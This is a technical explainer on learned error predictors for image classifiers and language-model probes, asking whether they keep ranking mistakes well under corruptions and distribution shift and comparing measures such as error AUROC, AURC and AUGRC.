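# Do learned error predictors still work on corrupted and shifted data?

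## What a learned error predictor is and what transfer means

A learned error predictor is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether another model's output is right or wrong. People build them because accurate models still make mistakes, and a mistake does less harm if someone catches it before acting on it. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) calls this task "failure prediction", which means working out at run time whether a trained model has made the correct decision on a given input. Closely related work is called "misclassification detection" or "selective classification".

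Suppose a wildlife reserve uses an image classifier to identify the animals in its automatic camera photographs, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. Staff mark a few thousand of its answers right or wrong and train a second network, the error predictor, on those marks. The error predictor gives each new photograph a score, which is high when the classifier is probably right, and staff check only the photographs with low scores. The reserve then switches to cameras with a different lens and flash, and the classifier makes more mistakes, including new kinds. The error predictor has transferred if it still gives its lowest scores to the classifier's mistakes on the new photographs.

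### Base model, confidence score and threshold

The classifier in this example is the *base model*, the model whose mistakes someone wants to predict. A base model can also be a language model that answers questions or a policy that controls a robot. Each of its outputs has an *error label*, which is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label depends on the model as well as the input, since one classifier may misidentify a blurred photograph of a lynx that a better one gets right. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to tests that judge a score by how well it picks out unusual inputs, because a classifier can get an unusual input right.

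A *confidence score* is any number attached to an output and used to rank outputs from most to least likely to be correct. It may come from a learned error predictor or from something much simpler. The user picks a *threshold*, and the system accepts outputs that score at or above it and abstains on the rest, meaning it withholds its answer. What happens after it abstains depends on the application. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, mention handing over to a human, switching to a back-up system with other sensors, or sounding an alarm. If the reserve's system accepts 800 photographs out of 1,000 and gets 16 of those wrong, its *coverage* (the share accepted) is 80% and its *selective risk* (the error rate among the accepted) is 2%. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and if the score ranks outputs well, it also lowers the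 risk.

The standard simple confidence score for an image classifier is the *maximum softmax probability*, which can be read directly from the classifier's output. Most image classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the score is the largest of these numbers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for catching errors, and later papers compare their methods against it. The corresponding score for a language model is the *sequence probability*, the probability that the model gives to its own answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces of text.

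### Ranking and calibration

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported two facts about the maximum softmax probability that seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the wrong answers of their classifier had an average probability of 80%, which looks hopeless as a warning. Yet a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. The first figure bears on *calibration*, whether outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The second measures *ranking*, whether right outputs score above wrong ones. Four photographs are enough to show that a score can have either property without the other:

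| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Overconfident score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B | right | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| C | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| D | wrong | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The overconfident score ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.96 accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones. But it is poorly calibrated, because it averages 0.96 when only half the answers are right. The flat score is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the answers marked 0.50 are right, but it is useless for choosing which photographs to check.

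Ranking is what matters for filtering outputs. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a user can set a threshold on a validation set with a rule such as "reject the lowest 20%", which doesn't require calibrated scores. Calibration matters when a person reads the score as a probability. A change of camera can also damage ranking and calibration separately. If all four overconfident scores dropped by 0.2, the ranking would still be perfect, but the old threshold of 0.96 would reject everything.

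### The learned predictors

ConfidNet, the method of Corbière and colleagues, is motivated by a weakness of the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest class probability even when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier assigns an image of a wolf probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for wolf and 0.10 for fox. The maximum softmax probability is 0.60, but the probability of the true class is only 0.30, which would be a much better warning. If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because some other class must have a higher probability. Between these thresholds, the prediction can be right or wrong.

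The true class is unknown at run time, so ConfidNet learns to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to it. ConfidNet is a stack of five dense layers that takes the classifier's internal features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability on the training images. Corbière and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of the layers that extract the features, which leaves the classifier's own weights and predictions unchanged.

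DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a confidence output *c* to the classifier and train the two together. Their analogy is a student who may ask for hints in a test at a small penalty per hint. During training, the loss uses adjusted class probabilities

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

where p is the classifier's prediction and y is the correct answer. A low *c* therefore mixes in more of the answer. The price is a penalty of −λ log c on top of the usual loss, where λ sets how expensive hints are. Take λ = 0.5 and an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.2. With no hint (c = 1) the loss is 1.61, and with half a hint (c = 0.5) it falls to about 0.86, so the hint pays. If the true class already gets 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. Training thus pushes *c* down on images that the classifier is likely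 to get wrong, without anyone having to supply confidence labels.

Deep Gamblers comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, and borrows from betting theory. A classifier for m classes gets one extra output, the *reservation score*, which stands for money kept back from the bet. Training maximises the logarithm of

o·(share on the true class) + (share reserved)

where o is the payoff of a winning bet. With a payoff of 3, a network that puts everything on the right class gets back 3. If it puts half on one class and reserves half, it gets 2 when that class is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, where a full bet would have lost everything. Liu and colleagues prove that the payoff has to lie between 1 and m to be of any use: below 1 the best strategy is never to bet, and above m it is never to hold anything back. A high reservation score signals doubt, so its negative serves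 as the confidence score.

For language models, the usual learned predictor is a *probe*, a small predictor trained on the network's internal activations (also called hidden states). An early and widely used example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that reads the activations of one layer of the language model and classifies a statement as true or false. Its output probability serves as the confidence score. Some probes are applied before the model starts its answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes one by Cencerrado and colleagues that reads the activations right after the question.

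ConfidNet and SAPLMA leave the base model unchanged, so a team can add either to a model already in use. DeVries and Taylor's method and Deep Gamblers change the classifier's training loss, which produces a different classifier with different mistakes. Some language-model methods also change the base model. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes calibration-tuning, which fine-tunes the language model itself to predict whether its answer is correct, with an extra loss term to preserve its ability to generate text. Changing the base model complicates comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and so appear better at detecting them.

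### What counts as shifted data

*In-distribution data* come from the same source as the training data, while *shifted data* come from a different source or have been altered. Quite different kinds of shift matter for error predictors.

An *image corruption* is an artificial change, such as noise, blur or fog, that is applied at graded severity and doesn't change the correct label. For example, a photograph of a deer is still labelled "deer" after fog is added. In a *subclass shift*, the classes stay the same but the test images come from variants or sites that were absent from training, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog, or tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides. The reserve's new cameras count as a subclass shift, since Jaeger and colleagues include changes of scanner or clinical site in that category.

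An *unseen class* is a harsher change. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears that is shown a meerkat. Every answer it can give is wrong, so the error label is 1 for all such images, and we can only test whether they score lower than correctly classified familiar images. The classifier might also receive a picture of a house number, from a dataset unrelated to animals.

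With language models, the usual shifts are a *new dataset* and a *new task*. A probe trained on trivia questions might be tested on science questions, or a probe trained on question answering might have to judge summaries of news articles. The data is shifted relative to the probe's training set, but the science questions may be no less familiar to the language model than the trivia. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) holds the test questions fixed and changes only the probe's training data. The language model's answers and their sequence probabilities then stay the same in every condition, so any drop in the probe's ranking performance is easy to attribute to the change in training data. Attribution is harder with a corrupted image, because fog affects the classifier, the error predictor and the maximum softmax probability all at once.

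### Why transfer is in doubt

A learned error predictor gets its rule from one set of mistakes. Suppose the reserve's old cameras had slow shutters, so most of the classifier's errors were blurred animals at night. A network trained on those errors could do very well by giving low scores to dark, blurred photographs. The new cameras take sharp pictures at night, but their flash washes out the markings on nearby animals, and the classifier misidentifies them. The old rule doesn't cover these errors. The maximum softmax probability uses no learned rule about mistakes, so it avoids this problem. But it can still be unreliable, because it comes from a classifier that also learned from the old cameras and may be confidently wrong on photographs from the new ones.

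The predictor may instead have learned something general about how a classifier behaves when it is unsure, which might carry over to new cameras and still add information that the softmax output lacks. High accuracy on familiar data is consistent with both possibilities.

SAPLMA shows how hard it is to tell whether a classifier has learned truth or only a feature that correlates with it in the training data. Azaria and Mitchell tested whether it generalized by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. But their training statements were all affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes fail on negated statements, a problem that holding out a topic would not have exposed. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports the conclusion drawn from this failure, that the classifier had learned a feature correlated with truth within its training distribution but not beyond it.

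Stacey and colleagues found that simple linear probes could still perform well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden states for less familiar data still contained information about correctness. The relation between hidden states and correctness seemed to change from one dataset to another. A probe may also rely on something other than the quality of the answer, such as the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little to comparisons across questions once question difficulty is taken into account, although they still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

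### Three questions about transfer

"Does the predictor transfer?" can mean at least three things: whether it ranks errors well on the shifted data, whether the shift reduces its performance more than the simple score's, or whether it ends up worse than the simple score. Papers often treat these as one question, but the answers can easily differ.

The invented numbers below illustrate this using *error AUROC*, the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the old cameras, the reserve's predictor reaches 0.93 and the maximum softmax probability reaches 0.88. If they fall to 0.82 and 0.80 on the new cameras, the predictor has lost more but is still better, so the staff should keep it. If the predictor falls to 0.74 instead, it still ranks outputs far better than chance, but the staff would do better with the maximum softmax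 probability. An evaluation of the predictor alone could miss this. If the two fall to 0.58 and 0.55, the predictor is still better, but neither score is much use for finding mistakes.

Someone choosing which score to deploy can decide by comparing the scores on the shifted data, provided that the better one ranks well enough to be useful. The relative loss is more of a diagnostic, a sign that the learned part is fragile and might do even worse under a larger shift.

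The simple score is a strong baseline. Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat it on every dataset they tried, but their test images always came from the same source as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method on a wide range of shifts, and none of them beat the simple score across the range. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trained classifiers with the same three methods and again found that simple probability scores were better at catching misclassified images. Work on probes often omits this comparison. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier tests of probe robustness and found that 46% of the papers had left out a strong unsupervised baseline, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the sequence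 probability would have done just as well without any training.

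## Choosing baselines and measures for a fair test

A fair test of transfer has five steps, in order: fixing the base model, choosing the simple scores to compare against, choosing the shifts, choosing the measures of ranking, and tuning every adjustable setting on in-distribution data only. The base model comes first because its answers determine which outputs count as errors. Many examples below come from FD-Shifts, the benchmark Jaeger and colleagues built to compare confidence scores.

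### Fix the base model

Every score in the comparison should rank the same outputs of the same base model. If the base models differ, their errors will too, and one set may be much easier to catch.

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and a score ranks its only mistake fifth from the top. Four of the nine right answers score higher than the mistake, so the error AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44. Now suppose a new training method damages the classifier so that it also gets the three lowest-ranked photographs wrong, but all ten scores stay the same. The right answer now has the higher score in 22 of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the error AUROC rises to 0.92, even though the classifier makes four mistakes instead of one.

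A method that alters the classifier also changes the errors it has to detect, so in effect each such method faces a different test. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary methods that output identical scores. The method that lowers the classifier's accuracy gets the best result. DeVries and Taylor's method and Deep Gamblers are both susceptible to this problem.

One precaution is to compute the simple score on the altered classifier too. Jaeger and colleagues did this for Deep Gamblers. On in-distribution data with a convolutional network, a softmax score from the Deep Gamblers classifier was the best method on three of their six datasets, ahead of the reservation score that Deep Gamblers was designed to produce. The changed training loss seems to have improved the classifier's ordinary probabilities, which they could not have seen by only comparing the reservation score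 with a separate standard classifier.

Even when a method leaves the classifier unchanged, researchers should check that its baseline uses the same classifier. ConfidNet adds layers to a finished classifier, but in FD-Shifts the CIFAR-100 classifier used with ConfidNet was right on 73.3% of the in-distribution test images, against 75.1% for the one used with the maximum softmax probability. (CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.) The gap comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Jaeger and colleagues decided separately for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout, and the decisions differed. Measuring what ConfidNet's extra layers contribute requires comparing it with the maximum softmax probability of the same classifier.

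### Choose simple scores and compute them precisely

Every test on image classifiers should include the maximum softmax probability, and every test on generated text should include the sequence probability. FD-Shifts includes other scores that need no training on errors. *Predictive entropy* measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The *maximum logit* is the largest class score before the softmax. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps dropout on at test time, runs each image through the network 50 times and averages the softmax outputs. It is a strong baseline, but it needs 50 passes per image and can change the classifier's answers.

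Rounding can ruin the simplest of these scores. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that the ranking got much worse when they stored raw class scores as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. Even in the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006, so the softmax rounds anything much closer to 1 to exactly 1. Two photographs with top probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻¹² then get the same score.

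Going back to 32 bits did not solve the problem for accurate classifiers. The table gives the error AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on in-distribution test images in FD-Shifts. The vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Classifier and dataset | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
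| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

On CIFAR-10, rounding at 32 bits affected 82% of the vision transformer's outputs but only about 1.5% of the convolutional network's. The transformer was right on 98.8% of the images and gave most of them a probability very close to 1, where the rounding happens.

The damage matters because 32-bit is the default. A learned predictor with an error AUROC of 0.90 on that transformer would seem to beat the simple score by four points, when it actually trails by five. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw class scores to 64 bits before the softmax, or first dividing them by a constant (temperature scaling), which can keep the probabilities away from 1.

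Rounding also produces tied scores, which programs handle differently. Jaeger and colleagues found that one widely available program ordered tied outputs arbitrarily, which added noise to the result. Another program let the error rate drop to zero below the lowest coverage a threshold could reach, which favoured methods with many tied scores at the top. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, avoids both problems by using the error rate expected if the tied outputs were in random order.

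### Choose the shifts

Jaeger and colleagues derive three requirements for testing confidence scores. The test needs a single standard measure that applies to any score and accounts for the score's effect on the classifier. It needs a wide variety of shifts. It also needs labels based on whether the classifier made a mistake, not on whether the input looks unusual. Earlier work often covered too few kinds of shift. Research on misclassification used in-distribution test images almost exclusively, while research on unusual inputs used only unseen classes. Tests of language-model probes have a similar gap, since 54% of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed covered only one type of shift.

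FD-Shifts trains classifiers on six datasets and tests each on in-distribution images and at least one kind of shift:

| Training data | Content | Convolutional network | Shifts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | small custom network | unseen classes | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | VGG-13 | corruptions, unseen classes | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | VGG-13 | corruptions, subclasses, unseen classes | 5 |
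| iWildCam | wildlife camera photographs | ResNet-50 | new camera sites, unseen classes | 5 |
| CAMELYON-17 | tissue slides | ResNet-50 | new hospital | 10 |
| BREEDS-Entity-13 | photographs in 13 broad classes | ResNet-50 | subclasses | 2 |

The corruptions come in 15 types at five levels of severity. For the subclass shift on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues train on broad classes and hold out one narrow class from each. Repeated runs matter because training is partly random, and they use ten for CAMELYON-17 because its results vary so much from run to run.

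The FD-Shifts benchmark compares the simple scores with three learned predictors: ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers' reservation score, and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output. In a second set of tests, which uses a vision transformer as the classifier, Jaeger and colleagues compare the simple scores with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class. These tests don't include the three learned predictors, so the FD-Shifts results on learned predictors come only from convolutional networks.

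To test a score on unseen classes, Jaeger and colleagues mix images from those classes with familiar ones and remove the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Otherwise, good performance at catching ordinary mistakes could hide poor performance on unseen classes, or the reverse.

### Measures of ranking

**Error AUROC** compares every right output with every wrong one:

error AUROC = (pairs in which the right output scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong output)

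AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A random order gives 0.5 on average and a perfect order gives 1, regardless of how many errors the base model makes.

**AURC** is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Sort the outputs from the highest score to the lowest and accept them one at a time. If R_k is the error rate among the first k outputs, then for n outputs

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) ÷ n

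*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) uses this definition and gives the example of a CIFAR-100 classifier that is wrong on about 29% of images at full coverage but on only about 6% when it answers just the half it is more confident about. The area under the curve of error rate against coverage is smaller when the error rate falls faster as coverage shrinks.

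AURC also rises when the base model makes more mistakes, even if the ranking is perfect. With ten outputs and two errors, both ranked last, the selective risk is 0 for the first eight coverages, then 1/9 and 2/10. These sum to 0.311, so AURC is 0.031. If the base model instead makes five errors, again all ranked last, the selective risk is 0 for the first five coverages, then 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, and AURC is 0.177. That is more than five times higher, although error AUROC is 1 in both cases and no score could have ranked the outputs better.

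**Excess AURC** is meant to remove this effect. It is AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking would reach with the same number of errors. For n outputs with E errors, Geifman and colleagues give that value as

AURC of a perfect ranking = [1/(n − E + 1) + 2/(n − E + 2) + … + E/n] ÷ n

In both cases above, the AURC we just calculated is that of a perfect ranking, so excess AURC is 0. For large test sets, the perfect value can be approximated by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate at full coverage. With 10,000 images, the approximation gave 0.04800, against an exact value of 0.04802. With ten outputs, it is much too rough. It gives 0.153 for the case with five errors, so a perfect ranking would seem to have an excess AURC of 0.024.

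The FD-Shifts paper's formula for excess AURC appears to leave out the term r. The paper also prints the formula in two forms, with opposite signs on the logarithmic part. For the perfect ranking with five errors, one form gives about 0.52 and the other about −0.17, but the answer should be close to 0. Anyone who needs excess AURC should use the formula from Geifman and colleagues.

Even the correct formula for excess AURC removes the effect of accuracy only for a perfect ranking. A random ranking's expected AURC equals the error rate. With two errors in ten predictions, its expected excess AURC is 0.200 − 0.031 = 0.169, and with five errors it is 0.500 − 0.177 = 0.323. The excess nearly doubles, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. This is a serious drawback in tests of transfer, because models usually make more errors on shifted data.

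Rescaling solves that problem. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of models that identify molecules, divides excess AURC by the excess of a random ranking, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. The **prediction-rejection ratio**, which Stacey and colleagues use for language models, applies the same idea to a curve of average correctness as the system rejects more and more outputs:

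prediction-rejection ratio = (area for the score − area for a random ranking) ÷ (area for a perfect ranking − area for a random ranking)

A prediction-rejection ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. If outputs are simply right or wrong and both measures use the full curve, the ratio equals 1 minus the rescaled excess AURC. The ratio is useful for generated text because it allows degrees of correctness, whereas error AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong. For example, a summary with one false sentence out of five can count as mostly correct.

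### The dispute over confident errors

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including Jaeger, later objected in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to the few errors with the highest scores.

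The weighting follows from the definition. An error at the top of the list counts in the selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it is one of very few accepted outputs. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors have different costs, writes AURC as a weighted sum of the errors, in which an error at rank j has the weight

[1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n] ÷ n

With 1,000 outputs, an error at the very top counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle.

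Traub and colleagues propose replacing the selective risk with a *generalised risk*, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. In the earlier example of 16 mistakes among 800 accepted photographs out of 1,000, the selective risk was 2%, but the generalised risk is 16/1,000, or 1.6%. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is **AUGRC**. An error at the top of 1,000 outputs now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC can also be calculated from the accuracy *a* and the error AUROC:

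AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term comes from ranking mistakes, and the second is what remains with a perfect ranking. If we pick two outputs at random and use the first one's score as the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that the second output is wrong and the system accepts it.

The next table shows all the measures for five rankings of ten outputs, where rank 1 has the highest score. The AUGRC values come from the formula above.

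| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Prediction-rejection ratio | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1, 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | −0.61 | 0.100 |
| 5, 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 | 0.165 |

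The ranking with errors at positions 1 and 10 has the same accuracy and error AUROC as the ranking with errors at positions 5 and 6, but twice the AURC. The last ranking has lower accuracy and a lower error AUROC than the ranking with errors at positions 1 and 10, yet its AURC is better. Excess AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio behave the same way, because both are rescaled versions of AURC when outputs are either right or wrong.

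On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the reservation score of Deep Gamblers came with a more accurate classifier and a higher error AUROC than an entropy score based on Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. They traced this to a few confident errors among the 446 that the Deep Gamblers classifier made. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may have penalised the score for mistakes in the dataset. Across FD-Shifts, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six in-distribution test sets. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set and found that the order under each measure was largely stable.

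Other researchers see the weight on confident errors as a strength. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC because AUGRC gives less weight to the high-confidence outputs it aims to evaluate. The two measures ranked its methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the gap between two of the malware detectors was 0.87 points on excess AURC and only 0.26 on AUGRC. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) criticises error AUROC instead, because a higher value doesn't guarantee a better curve of accuracy against coverage, so it can favour the wrong method. In the table above, there is an example where error AUROC and AURC favour different methods, and which measure we should trust depends on how bad we think a confident error is.

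The choice between AURC and AUGRC depends on how people will use the score. If a system accepts only its most confident tenth of outputs, an error at the top does real harm, and AURC's large weight on it is appropriate. If staff reject only the lowest 20%, the system accepts both an error at rank 1 and an error in the middle, so it makes little sense to count the first eleven times as much as the second. For most tests of error predictors, AUGRC seems the better summary, partly because benchmark labels are imperfect. When the two measures lead to different conclusions, someone should check the most confident errors by hand.

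None of these measures accounts for how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC and excess AURC, even though one ranks the more serious errors higher. If missing a lynx matters far more to the reserve than confusing two kinds of deer, the staff need a measure that accounts for that difference.

### Matching the measure to the question

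Error AUROC is a suitable measure of how well the predictor ranks errors on shifted data, because its values for chance and perfect ranking stay the same when the error rate changes. The prediction-rejection ratio serves the same purpose for graded text. Neither measure shows how many errors remain among the accepted predictions, so an evaluator should also report the selective risk at a few realistic coverages. *ShiftGuard* uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

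Comparing how far each one's error AUROC falls shows whether the shift harms the predictor more than the simple score. Measures that depend on the classifier's accuracy can hide the difference. In the earlier example of the reserve's new cameras, the predictor's error AUROC fell by 0.11 (from 0.93 to 0.82) and that of the maximum softmax probability by 0.08 (from 0.88 to 0.80). If the classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 70% at the same time, AUGRC rises by almost the same amount for both, 0.0715 for the predictor and 0.0712 for the simple score. The extra errors cause most of both increases, and they also give each point of error AUROC more weight in AUGRC. AURC and excess AURC have the same weakness because they also change with the error rate.

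Comparing the predictor with the simple score is easier if both use the same base model. Both are then evaluated on the same errors in the same test set, so the accuracy term in AUGRC cancels out, and AUGRC and error AUROC always rank the two scores the same way. For the same reason, AURC, excess AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio always give the same ranking as one another. The two groups of measures can then differ only because they weight confident errors differently, so reporting one measure from each group is enough.

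If the base models differ, the evaluator needs AUGRC or AURC, because error AUROC and excess AURC leave out the cost of additional mistakes. ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 are a good example. These are their in-distribution results in FD-Shifts, with AUGRC from Traub and colleagues and excess AURC calculated here from the reported averages:

| | ConfidNet | Softmax averaged over dropout |
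|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Error AUROC | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Excess AURC | about 0.033 | about 0.034 |
| AURC | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| AUGRC | 0.058 | 0.053 |

ConfidNet ranks errors better, but it has more of them to rank, and the complete system with dropout lets fewer through. A team choosing between the two systems should compare them by AURC or AUGRC and pick dropout if it has the compute for the 50 passes.

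*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses excess AURC as the main measure, AUGRC as a second and error AUROC as a check. Its method, CANARY, adds a distance between internal features to the maximum softmax probability. Jaeger and colleagues had warned against excess AURC because it ignores any harm a method does to the classifier, but CANARY can't do such harm because it leaves the classifier frozen. Shin and Kim also describe excess AURC as comparable between classifiers of different accuracy. The random rankings above show that this claim is too strong, but their comparisons of two scores on one classifier don't depend on it.

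### Tune only on in-distribution data

Learned predictors have settings to choose, such as the payoff in Deep Gamblers or the number of training rounds, while the maximum softmax probability has none. Choosing the payoff that works best on foggy images and then reporting the result on foggy images gives the learned predictor an unfair advantage. The result also no longer tests transfer, because in practice nobody knows in advance which shift will occur.

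In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 in-distribution images from each main dataset for tuning. They trained Deep Gamblers with payoffs from 2.2 up to 20, depending on the dataset, and kept the one with the best AURC on those images. The measure used for tuning can change which payoff is selected. For one Deep Gamblers score on the house-number data, selecting by AURC gave a payoff of 6, while Traub and colleagues got a payoff of 3 when they selected by AUGRC. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before tuning and use the same one for every method.

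Shin and Kim have only one important setting to tune, the weight of the maximum softmax probability relative to the feature distance. They split the clean validation images in half, find the weight with the best error AUROC on one half, and check it on the other. They do this five times with different splits, average the results, and keep the weight fixed for every shifted test. A single weight chosen this way can overfit only slightly, but a network with thousands of parameters can overfit much more, so it needs a larger validation set and more repeated runs.

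### Vary the test data or the training data

Testing whether an error predictor transfers requires test data that differ from its training data. There are two ways to create this mismatch.

FD-Shifts fixes the training data and varies the test data. This resembles deployment, where a finished system receives images from new cameras or new hospitals. But the shift also changes how hard the test is. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional classifier is right on 75% of clean images but only 47% of corrupted ones. Blur can remove the details that separate two classes, and then even a predictor trained on blurred images might struggle to distinguish right answers from lucky guesses. A fall in error AUROC may therefore come from a harder test, a rule that doesn't transfer, or both. The simple score is only a partial control, since the shift changes it too.

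ProbeDrift, the framework of Stacey and colleagues, fixes the test data and varies the training data of the probe. For each test dataset, they train probes in five settings:

1. on training examples from the same dataset
2. on a range of other datasets, covering both the same task and a different one
3. on a single other dataset for the same task
4. on a range of datasets for a different task
5. on a single dataset for a different task

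The amount of training data stays constant, so a probe can't do worse merely because it saw fewer examples. Only this design keeps the test equally difficult across settings, because the questions and answers never change. Sequence probability therefore serves as a fixed baseline. For the short-answer datasets with one Llama model, its prediction-rejection ratio is 0.57 in all five settings.

Because this design keeps the test constant, the sequence probability's performance can't drop, so the design can't show whether new data would hurt the probe more. It also doesn't show how the language model itself performs on unfamiliar questions. The design suits only predictors that are separate from the base model. Retraining Deep Gamblers on other data would produce a different classifier with different errors, so the test would no longer be constant.

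An evaluator with enough labelled shifted data can train a second predictor on some of it, purely as a reference, and test it on other images from the same source. Suppose a predictor trained on clear photographs has an error AUROC of 0.93 on clear photographs and 0.80 on foggy ones. If a predictor trained on foggy photographs reaches only 0.81 on the same foggy test images, the original predictor has transferred about as well as it could, and its score dropped because fog makes errors harder to detect. If the reference predictor reaches 0.92, the foggy photographs contain usable information about errors that the original predictor does not use.

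## Testing under image corruptions

Image corruptions are the easiest kind of shift to test, because a program can apply them at any chosen strength to images that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set, ImageNet-C. It is based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and contains 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Three types are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (altered contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same types to the small CIFAR photographs.

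Corruption test sets imitate ordinary damage, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the worst possible change to an image. But they leave out some ordinary changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. An error predictor that does well on ImageNet-C could still fail on a photo of an animal half hidden by a branch.

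### Running the test

The base model and the error predictor should both train only on clean images. The random alterations that many teams apply to training images to make a classifier more robust should not resemble the test corruptions. If they include blur, blur is no longer new to the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers with slight rotations, mirror images and cut-out patches, none of which resembles the 15 corruptions.

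The tester then runs the classifier on each of the 75 combinations of type and severity, marks its answers right or wrong, and computes the error AUROC of the learned predictor and of the simple score on the same answers. For each severity, the tester averages each AUROC over the 15 types and reports the two averages alongside the classifier's accuracy.

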